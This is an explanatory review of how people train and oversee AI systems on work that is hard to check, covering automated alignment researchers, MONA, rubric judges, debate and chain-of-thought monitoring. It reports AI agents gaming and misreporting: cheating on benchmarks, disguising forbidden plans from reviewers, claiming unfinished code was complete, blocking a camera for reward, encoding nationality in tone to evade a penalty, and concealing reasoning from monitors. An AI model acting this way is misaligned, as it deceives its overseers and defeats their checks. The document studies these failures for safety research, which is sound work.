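Starting from a human idea didn't help either. In 30 runs that began with one, the automated researchers did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But all 60 runs also drew on the survey of published research, so the automated researchers had plenty of human ideas either way.

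### Cheating when the score is the goal

Another AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the automated researchers' reasoning, and Chen and colleagues excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In 10, it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, and in 8 it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, by repeating a method that already worked and getting a lucky score.

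Monitoring can detect cheating but cannot rule it out, so the other 1,562 attempts were not necessarily honest. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring or cherry-pick its results.

An earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), showed how inventive such agents can be. It studied how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which are often wrong. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% without those answers recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

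The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues had also prepared tasks in mathematics and coding, but the agents found ways to solve them that ignored the weak model. In mathematics, they relied on the most common answer to a problem, which was usually correct. In coding, they identified which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.

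A score of 0.97 out of 1 suggests near-completion only for one task and one pair of small models. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another good one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not drawn enough information out of the larger model. The general problem of supervising a stronger system remained unsolved.

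### From scores to a judgement about safety

Chen and colleagues' title limits their claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the qualifier. The limit matters because a failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so an automated researcher has no score to raise for it.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why even a long list of good results would not establish that a system is safe. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align and test the next. Before using a new system, its developers would need an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to be both low and calibrated. If developers give many systems a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of them should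 turn out to be scheming.

Some of the work behind such an assessment, such as writing the code for an experiment, is crisp because experts agree on whether it is right. Other parts, such as deciding what the experiment implies about a different system, are fuzzy. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Almost everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, even though nobody can write an exact rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

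Alignment research has many tasks whose progress can be checked but not their completion, because researchers can't measure their real goal directly. Developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. They instead use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. No score can settle how much these proxies reveal about the powerful system, so someone has to judge that.

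Scientists misjudge such questions too, but they can usually correct their mistakes later. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. Developers who wrongly believe that a powerful system is safe may release it, and it may cause damage before they find the mistake.

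### Errors that reviewers miss

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to spot, partly because developers train models on human approval. Suppose an AI agent's reports contain 100 mistakes, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and reviewers catch 45 of the obvious ones and 5 of the subtle ones. If training removes only the mistakes they caught, 50 remain, and 45 of those are subtle. The same reviewers now find no mistakes, down from 50, although the actual number has only halved.

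AI agents may also make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A model may also recognise who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer would never check. Eventually, an argument for a system's safety might rely on ideas that no person can follow.

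The amount of work to check is already a problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised and approved the result but did not have to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

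### Five studies with the same weakness

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies may share a weakness. Suppose a system passes five studies. A safe system would always pass, while an unsafe one would pass each study with probability 1/3, so each pass favours safety by 3 to 1.

If the five studies are independent, an unsafe system passes all of them with probability (1/3)⁵, or 1/243. A safe system is 243 times as likely to pass all five. Someone who started with even odds would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 0.4%.

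Now suppose that all five studies rely on the assumption that the system can't recognise a test. An unsafe system has a 1/3 chance of being able to recognise one, in which case it behaves well and passes all five. Otherwise it fails all five. Each study alone favours safety by 3 to 1, but all five together also favour it by only 3 to 1, because the result of one determines the results of the rest. The chance that the system is unsafe is then 25%, about 60 times as high as in the first calculation.

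Real studies probably fall in between. Suppose an unsafe system has a 1/5 chance of recognising every test, and so passing every study, and otherwise has a 1/6 chance of passing each study by luck. A pass on any single study again favours safety by 3 to 1, since 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/6) = 1/3.

| How an unsafe system could pass | Five studies | Twenty studies |
|---|---|---|
| By separate luck in each study | 243 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
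| By recognising every test, or by luck in each | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Only by recognising every test | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Automated researchers could easily produce fifteen more studies, but if these had the same weakness, they would add almost no evidence about safety. One good test of whether the system recognises when it is being tested would add far more.

Researchers can run that test only if they have noticed the assumption. The developers of seL4 could list what their proof assumed, but there may be nobody who knows which assumptions several hundred AI-written studies share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how a model's character forms. Studies may also share errors because copies of one model wrote them, or because the human reviewers have the same biases. A new ability can make many studies unreliable at once. If a system learned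 to influence its own training, for instance, this would happen to every study that had ruled out that ability.

### Carlsmith's case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about handing much of this work to AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
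|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | By whether a measurement improves | Making a model less sycophantic |
| Normal science | By experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether a plan for controlling future systems would work |

The division depends on how the work can be checked, not on how much imagination it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

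Carlsmith is optimistic about the first two kinds. Physicists and biologists have made clear progress and often reach agreement, so people seem able to judge normal science fairly well. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can run experiments at computer speed and look inside the model they are studying. Results from Chen and colleagues and from Wen and colleagues, both published after Carlsmith's essay, support his optimism about number-go-up research but provide less evidence about normal science.

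He is more worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about questions that are centuries old. But he argues that automated experiments could help here too, by testing ways for people to judge work they don't understand. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. This would be harder in philosophy, where there may be no agreed answer to compare with.

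One objection is that real research mixes all three kinds. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, raising the deception score was number-go-up research. Finding out why the audit ratings stopped improving would be normal science, and deciding whether a better rating makes a model safe to use would be conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about tasks that look crisp. An agent that searches for bad behaviour must decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does.

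Carlsmith concedes much of this. He accepts that capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, also mixes these kinds of research, and that a case for a system's safety is "at least in part, a conceptual project". He hopes people could do most of the conceptual work needed to build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers, and that those systems could then help with the rest.

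The objection weakens the idea that conceptual questions can wait, though it doesn't defeat Carlsmith's case for automating experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents made no general progress when they had only one benchmark. Much of their success therefore depended on a human decision about what to measure. Carlsmith also points out that developers can try again if a misjudgement spoils an attempt to make a model more capable, but may not get the chance after a misjudged safety case.

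### Unfinished work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that when he gave models long and difficult tasks, they often stopped early and said they had finished. They were most likely to skip the difficult parts, especially where it was hard to see whether the work was complete, and in their reports they played down what was missing.

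In one case Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that people could interrupt it while it was running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. All the existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model presented the old versions as deliberately kept for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, the model admitted it had not.

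Greenblatt also used other copies of the model as reviewers. They caught many problems, especially when he told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for, but a confident report could mislead them. Their ratings sometimes had little to do with real progress, because attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task. With a lot of effort, he solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another, using instructions and reviews designed for those problems.

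Greenblatt suspects that training caused most of this. If a grader can't distinguish a finished task from one that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, and looking finished takes less work. He doesn't think the models were following a secret plan. He admits that, unlike most users, he gives them tasks near the limit of their ability and often leaves them unsupervised, so most users would see these problems less often.

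### Whether newer models will do better

In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear, on tasks about as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to continue on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts often disagree and no program can score the result, such as conceptual alignment research. He reasoned that companies earn more from fixing the faults that customers notice.

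The evidence available when Greenblatt wrote was mixed. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks unfinished than Opus 4.5 but cheated more, though he had also begun to give it harder work. Anthropic described its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned yet by a significant margin, but it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after being clearly told not to.

Chen and colleagues later found a much lower rate, 2.4%, for Opus 4.8, but a separate program scored that work, so an exaggerated report could not raise the score. The result is encouraging for research with clear measurements, though it does not test Greenblatt's exception. Testing that exception would be difficult because counting how often a model oversells an argument about future AI systems requires knowing how good the argument is.

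One AI company employee accepted Greenblatt's observations but put more weight on the good news that current models don't appear to scheme and usually admit their mistakes when asked. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, suggested that honest mistakes may be more dangerous than overselling. Users can catch a model overselling on ordinary tasks, so developers know about the problem and have a reason to fix it. But a model that tried its best might still fail at the hardest alignment problems and produce a solution that looked right to both people and the model. Asking it directly whether it had finished, which worked for Greenblatt, would not help because the model would sincerely answer yes.

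## Training and oversight methods for each class

A model can't correct mistakes it doesn't recognize, so someone else has to, and what they can do depends on what they can check. This table compares the earlier cases by what a developer could use to train a system on such work and what an overseer could use to judge that work.

| Class | Case | Training signal | Oversight | Characteristic failure |
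|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Porting a program | Tests passed, in part or in full | Rerun the tests, read some of the code | The program passes every test and fails where nobody tested |
| Completion only | Proving a theorem | A finished proof that a checker accepts | Run the checker, read the theorem's statement | Nearly every attempt earns nothing |
| Progress only | Removing security flaws | Each flaw that a test case confirms | Confirm each find, use different kinds of searcher | People mistake a quiet search for a safe program |
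| Progress only, with something to hide | Disarming Syria | Items found and destroyed | Sample the listed sites, search beyond the list | The score measures progress against a false list |
| Progress only, safety unconfirmed | Alignment research | Benchmark scores | Hold back some benchmarks, judge what the rest mean | Scores rise while unnoticed faults remain |
| Neither until decades later | Housing vouchers | Early measures, outcomes of older programmes | Hold a lottery and wait | Early measures point the wrong way |
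| Neither | The missile crisis | People's opinion of a decision | Review what the decision-maker knew | Judges reward luck or a persuasive account |

Developers have good methods for the first two rows. They can train on test results or finished proofs, and rewarding individual steps helps when the model already succeeds occasionally. In the other rows, they have no reliable way to check completion in time to use the result. They can instead have an overseer approve each step in advance, score the work against a list of criteria, have AI systems debate in front of a judge, or train on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over.

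### Ought's case for supervising process

People often trust work before seeing a result. In its 2022 argument for supervising process, Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them, and no later event will confirm the date.

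Ought wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way. A developer would break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, then train the system on people's demonstrations and ratings of the short tasks. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard the irrelevant and badly designed ones, and summarise the rest. A person can judge each step without waiting to see what the supplements do.

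One reason not to train AI only on results is that doing so favours work whose results arrive quickly. Developers can easily collect data on what keeps people watching videos or persuades them in a short conversation. Data on the effects of a policy over thirty years is expensive or impossible to get. If developers can train only on results, AI will get better at persuasion faster than at policy.

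Ought's other reason is safety. A system rewarded for a measured result may eventually be able to corrupt the measurement more easily than it can do the work. If people understand each part's role and reward each part only for performing it, no part gains by tampering with that measurement.

Ought acknowledged that history counted against its approach, since systems trained as a whole on the final score had replaced early vision and language programs made of parts that people designed separately. It hoped that an advanced process-based system would protect itself by having one part reject any change that made the others harder to understand. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's post asked why the people running such a system would keep this rule when dropping it would raise their score.

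DeepSeek later found that rewarding final answers worked better for it than scoring steps, which supports the commenter. But DeepSeek was training on problems with known answers, where Ought's argument is weakest.

### How MONA works

Rewarding steps does not by itself stop a model from planning to exploit a later reward. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with everything that follows from it. At step *i*, training favours the action with the highest expected value of

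*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + *r*ᵢ₊₂ + … + *r*ₙ

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *n* is the last step. An early action that makes a later reward easier to get will therefore become more likely, even if it does so by spoiling the check on which that reward depends.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing the later terms. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and training works like this:

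1. The model takes a step.
2. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The model's reward is *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ, the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval.
4. Training adjusts the model's behaviour at that step using this reward alone.

Training then rewards only foresight that comes from the overseer. The approval *a*ᵢ is a progress check, but it depends on the overseer's forecast.

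Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests get a reward of 0.9 for being correct, and the program then passes 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests also get 0.9 for being correct, but the program passes all of them, for a total of 1.9, so ordinary training favours them. Under MONA, both sets get 0.9 at the first step, so training doesn't favour the trivial ones. If the overseer also approves of thoroughness, training favours the thorough tests.

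Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model trained with MONA has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but none to influence rewards at later steps. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and both methods received exactly the same rewards in the main experiments.

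The first setting was the test-writing task above, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model. The reward for writing tests ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then a program that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held out. The model trained with MONA had a lower reward but wrote better programs.

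In the second setting of *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025), the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions with almost no penalties, which should have been impossible without using nationality.

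The model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. A Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the model described these finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model described the same figures with concern. Either version would have seemed sensible to someone who read it alone. Under MONA, the model scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

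The penalty probably did not teach the model to hide its behavior. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used the coded tone. They think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality, so it learned the indirect approach first.

The third setting was a small grid on which a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the program could score twice by pushing one box in front of the camera to block its view. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that a neural network did this in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. It never did so after training with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. In another version, Farquhar and colleagues made training take more future steps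 into account, and the program became more likely to block the camera.

### Where MONA's approval has to come from

In MONA, the overseer's approval has to depend on whether a step looks good beforehand. Basing approval on what happened afterward gradually turns MONA back into ordinary training. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's forecast by playing the task out to the end, with a frozen copy of the model making the final decision. The model learned to encode nationality in a way that influenced the frozen copy, and the discrimination returned.

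The perfect approval in the grid game came from a calculation that no overseer of real work could make. Heath replaced it with an approval model trained on examples. The best version produced no cheating, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low success rate may reflect too little training. The low rate also makes the absence of cheating less impressive, since a program that rarely finishes the task has had little opportunity to learn how to cheat.

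MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, some models wrote code that recognised each test and returned its expected answer. Smaller steps make such cheating easier to spot, but they give the overseer more steps to judge.

The method also reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, and later called it brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that looked good would probably have trained AlphaGo not to make it. In Go this would only hurt performance, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling step may be brilliant or may exploit the reward, and the overseer can't tell which.

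Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because those systems' cheating was still easy to detect and did little harm. Agents now work unsupervised for much longer and sometimes oversell unfinished work, so that advice may need revisiting.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considered essentially the same idea in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), before it was named MONA. He agrees that it solves one problem. If gaining a little unauthorised influence helps an AI do its task better, ordinary training rewards it, and the AI may become bolder. Training that never rewards an action for its consequences would not reinforce this behaviour.

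His main complaint is that such an AI might be nearly useless. He compares it to an employee who believes the world will end whenever they press "Send", and who cares only about the mark their boss would give the email, not about whether the project succeeds.

Suppose this employee is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. That may be the right question. But to reward it properly, the boss would have to recognise that it is more useful than thousands of similar questions, which would require knowing the project almost as well as the employee does.

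An AI's attempts to gather information are especially hard to judge. It might propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules. The overseer can't tell whether the AI is unsure, so training rewards purchases that seem informative to the overseer, whether or not the AI learns anything new from them.

Rohin Shah, one of MONA's inventors, answered a related worry in the comments on his post with Farquhar and Lindner. He argued that if an overseer wrongly approved of clicking "Menu" when the task is to book a restaurant table, the overseer would then approve of going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would be a little inefficient but not useless. He would also let the overseer see the immediate effect of each click.

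This is convincing for booking a table, where anybody can see what the next step should be. Byrnes's objection is much stronger for research, where the overseer may not know what it should be. Research is also one of the tasks that most need a substitute for the missing completion check. The AI could explain its reasons, but then training would also reward explanations that merely sound good.

Byrnes also thinks the AI could acquire long-term aims by accident. To predict what an overseer will approve, it has to think about what the overseer expects to happen later, and it might come to care about those later events. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls this a secondary concern and still rejects MONA mainly for the lost performance. He assumes that future AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and warns that his argument may not apply to language models.

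### Turning a rubric into a score

An overseer can grade work with a rubric instead of giving one overall verdict. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points, and a judge decides only whether the work meets each one. HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,600 criteria written by doctors. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. Some criteria carry negative points, so a bad enough answer scores below zero.

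Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the rubric is as follows:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a very young baby needs urgent care | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks how old the baby is | 5 | No | No |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 13/18 = 72% | 5/18 = 28% |

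With a language model as the judge, a developer can score thousands of answers and use the scores as rewards. The arithmetic that turns scores into a reward is exact, but the reward still depends on the judge's opinion and the choice of criteria.

The approach has worked on tasks that no program can score. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues reported in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that a model trained this way scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's single overall rating. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Zenan Huang and colleagues used about 5,000 examples to raise a model's results on writing and other open-ended tasks by 5.2%. The evidence for both gains is partly circular, because a rubric or a model judge also measured much of the improvement.

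### Models that please the judge

Huang and colleagues also saw their model exploit the rubrics. It began answers by flattering the user and ended them by praising its own work, so they had to add a rubric that penalised both. This kind of fix works only for exploits that someone has noticed.

Yulai Zhao and colleagues showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that model judges often accepted answers with no content, only a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". They discovered this when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote little except such openings.

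If a model solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts, and the judge accepts an answer containing only an empty opening 35% of the time, the empty answer receives three and a half times as much reward on average as an honest attempt. Harder tasks therefore require a judge with a lower error rate for honest work to receive more reward. Zhao and colleagues made a judge far more resistant to these empty answers by training it on examples of them.

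Human judges can also be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues trained models on ratings of how good their answers seemed. After the training, people who checked the answers under time pressure approved more of them, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and 18.3% on programming problems.

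More training on a flawed judge can therefore make a model worse. Heath cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which scores from a more reliable judge rose at first and then fell as training continued. A developer who has an occasional trustworthy check can stop training near the peak. On a task with no such check, the flawed judge's score keeps rising, and the developer can't tell when the model has started to get worse.

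### Decomposition and debate

A judge who can't assess a whole argument may be able to assess its parts. Decomposition breaks a question into smaller ones until a person can answer each, then combines the answers. This can take a lot of work because someone has to judge every step, and an argument might have 1,024 of them.

Debate reduces how much a judge has to check by having two AI systems argue opposite sides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Suppose one system defends a 1,024-step argument and its opponent knows which step is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which quarter, and so on. After ten rounds a single step remains, and the judge has to assess only that one.

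An honest debater has an advantage in this game because a false conclusion needs at least one false step, and the honest side only has to point to it. A dishonest debater who attacks a correct argument has to object to a particular step, which the judge will find is sound. Training rewards the winner, so if the judge is reliable on single steps, both systems should learn to argue honestly.

Debate tries to repair a one-sided check. If the opponent is as capable as the system that made the argument and is rewarded for exposing flaws, its failure to find any is much better evidence that none exist than an ordinary reviewer's failure would be.

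Irving and colleagues tested a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six pixels chosen at random identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters, each arguing for a different digit, took turns revealing six pixels in total, the judge was right 88.9% of the time.

### Experiments with language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote from the text. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

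These debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and a quotation can settle many questions about a story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the same problem as the debaters. Debate did better than a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, right or wrong. It also did better than a judge working alone on the reading task, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Research is more like those other tasks, because a supervisor often has the same data as the AI but lacks the ability to interpret it.

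Oversight also becomes less reliable when the overseer is much weaker than the system it oversees. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues measured this gap in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker chess player would expect to score about 9%. They estimated that oversight at that gap would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, and 10% of the time when the weaker system had to find a backdoor hidden in code. Debate had the highest success rate of the methods they tested.

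### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The game with 1,024 steps assumed that the honest debater could locate the error. In 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this assumption can fail. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find a false step.

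A dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large secret primes. To support the claim, the debater divides the numbers that could be the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one assertion is false. The honest debater can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. If the judge doesn't understand the test and asks which assertion is false, the honest debater has to search for the factor, which could take an enormous amount of computing.

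The judge can't reject every argument whose steps are too hard to examine, because an honest argument for a true conclusion may have such steps too.

### Prover and estimator

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of these claims, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. They repeat this until they reach a claim a person can judge.

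The estimator can respond without finding the flaw. In the example, it can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If the ranges were independent, the chance that all 1,000 were empty would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer shows that the number is prime. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either. If it picks a range at random and claims the estimate is too low, that range will be empty about as often as the estimate implied, so the prover will gain nothing on average.

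This protection can also weaken a correct argument. Suppose the number is prime, but the estimator gives a probability of 99.9% for each of the 1,000 ranges. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by correcting one, yet together they reduce the probability that the number is prime from 100% to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold doesn't meet this condition, though a conclusion supported by several separate lines of evidence may.

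When a question has a stable argument, an honest debater can provably win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The proof applies to idealised players and does not establish how many real questions have a stable argument.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate and decomposition could assess the safety of a whole AI system. The smaller questions that decomposition produces are still fuzzy, so experts may disagree about them too. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine answers that depend on one another, as with the five safety studies that shared a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is the case in alignment research.

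### Training on tasks that can be checked

A developer can also avoid judging the hard task by training a model on easier tasks with reliable answers and relying on it to generalise, or apply what it has learned to new cases. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues trained some models on easy questions and others on hard ones, then tested both on hard questions. Training on easy questions usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard ones did.

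Transfer can also produce unwanted behavior that few people would predict from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a set of non-coding questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers.

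Both experiments could measure transfer because somebody could judge the answers on the new task. Hase and colleagues had an answer key for the hard questions, so they could have trained on those questions directly. If a developer needs transfer because nobody can judge answers on the hard task, nobody can confirm that it worked.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this with the task of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A developer might train an AI on the seemingly closely related task of predicting the results of existing honesty tests, which have known answers. This might teach the AI what makes models honest, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the AI will learn to predict the results of bad tests.

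Some people expect that training on ever more tasks with checkable answers will eventually make models good at everything else. Models already write well, but this is weak evidence that such training will transfer to tasks that people judge badly. No program can score an essay, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers have been able to train on it directly.

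They suggest testing transfer on stand-in tasks with known answers. In one test, non-experts supervise the AI on a task that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't, and an expert marks the result. Another uses a research project that finished after the AI's training data ends. These tests could show that a method fails, but a success would be less conclusive, because someone would have to judge whether tasks that no expert can mark resemble the ones in the test.

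### Whether people can still read the steps

An overseer who approves steps, applies a rubric or judges a debate needs to understand what the AI has written. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called this a new opportunity for safety, because a monitor can search the text for an intention to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might not last.

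The text is useful only if the model needs it and doesn't disguise what it writes. Both conditions have weakened. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee models are deteriorating. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of the changes came faster than the institute's researchers had expected.

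To test whether models need to write out their reasoning, the institute gave them mathematics problems without letting them show any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would take to solve it. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. An overseer reading the chain of thought could therefore miss a substantial piece of reasoning.

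The institute also asked models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Results on this kind of test had been reassuring in March 2026, as the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* suggests. By December, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving things out, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they conceal their reasoning in ordinary use.

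OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Models reason better without writing when they start from a base model with lower perplexity, meaning one that predicts text more accurately. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows. Both abilities are only indirect measures of how well a monitor would do, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

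If so, the loss is partly a side effect of improving models, since developers deliberately lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in its models, as OpenAI has done.

MONA is less exposed to this than a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because its overseer judges the step the model proposes. In Byrnes's description, the model may think for hours in a way nobody can follow before proposing that step. But the proposal has to be readable, and the loan experiment showed that clear, sensible text can carry a hidden message.

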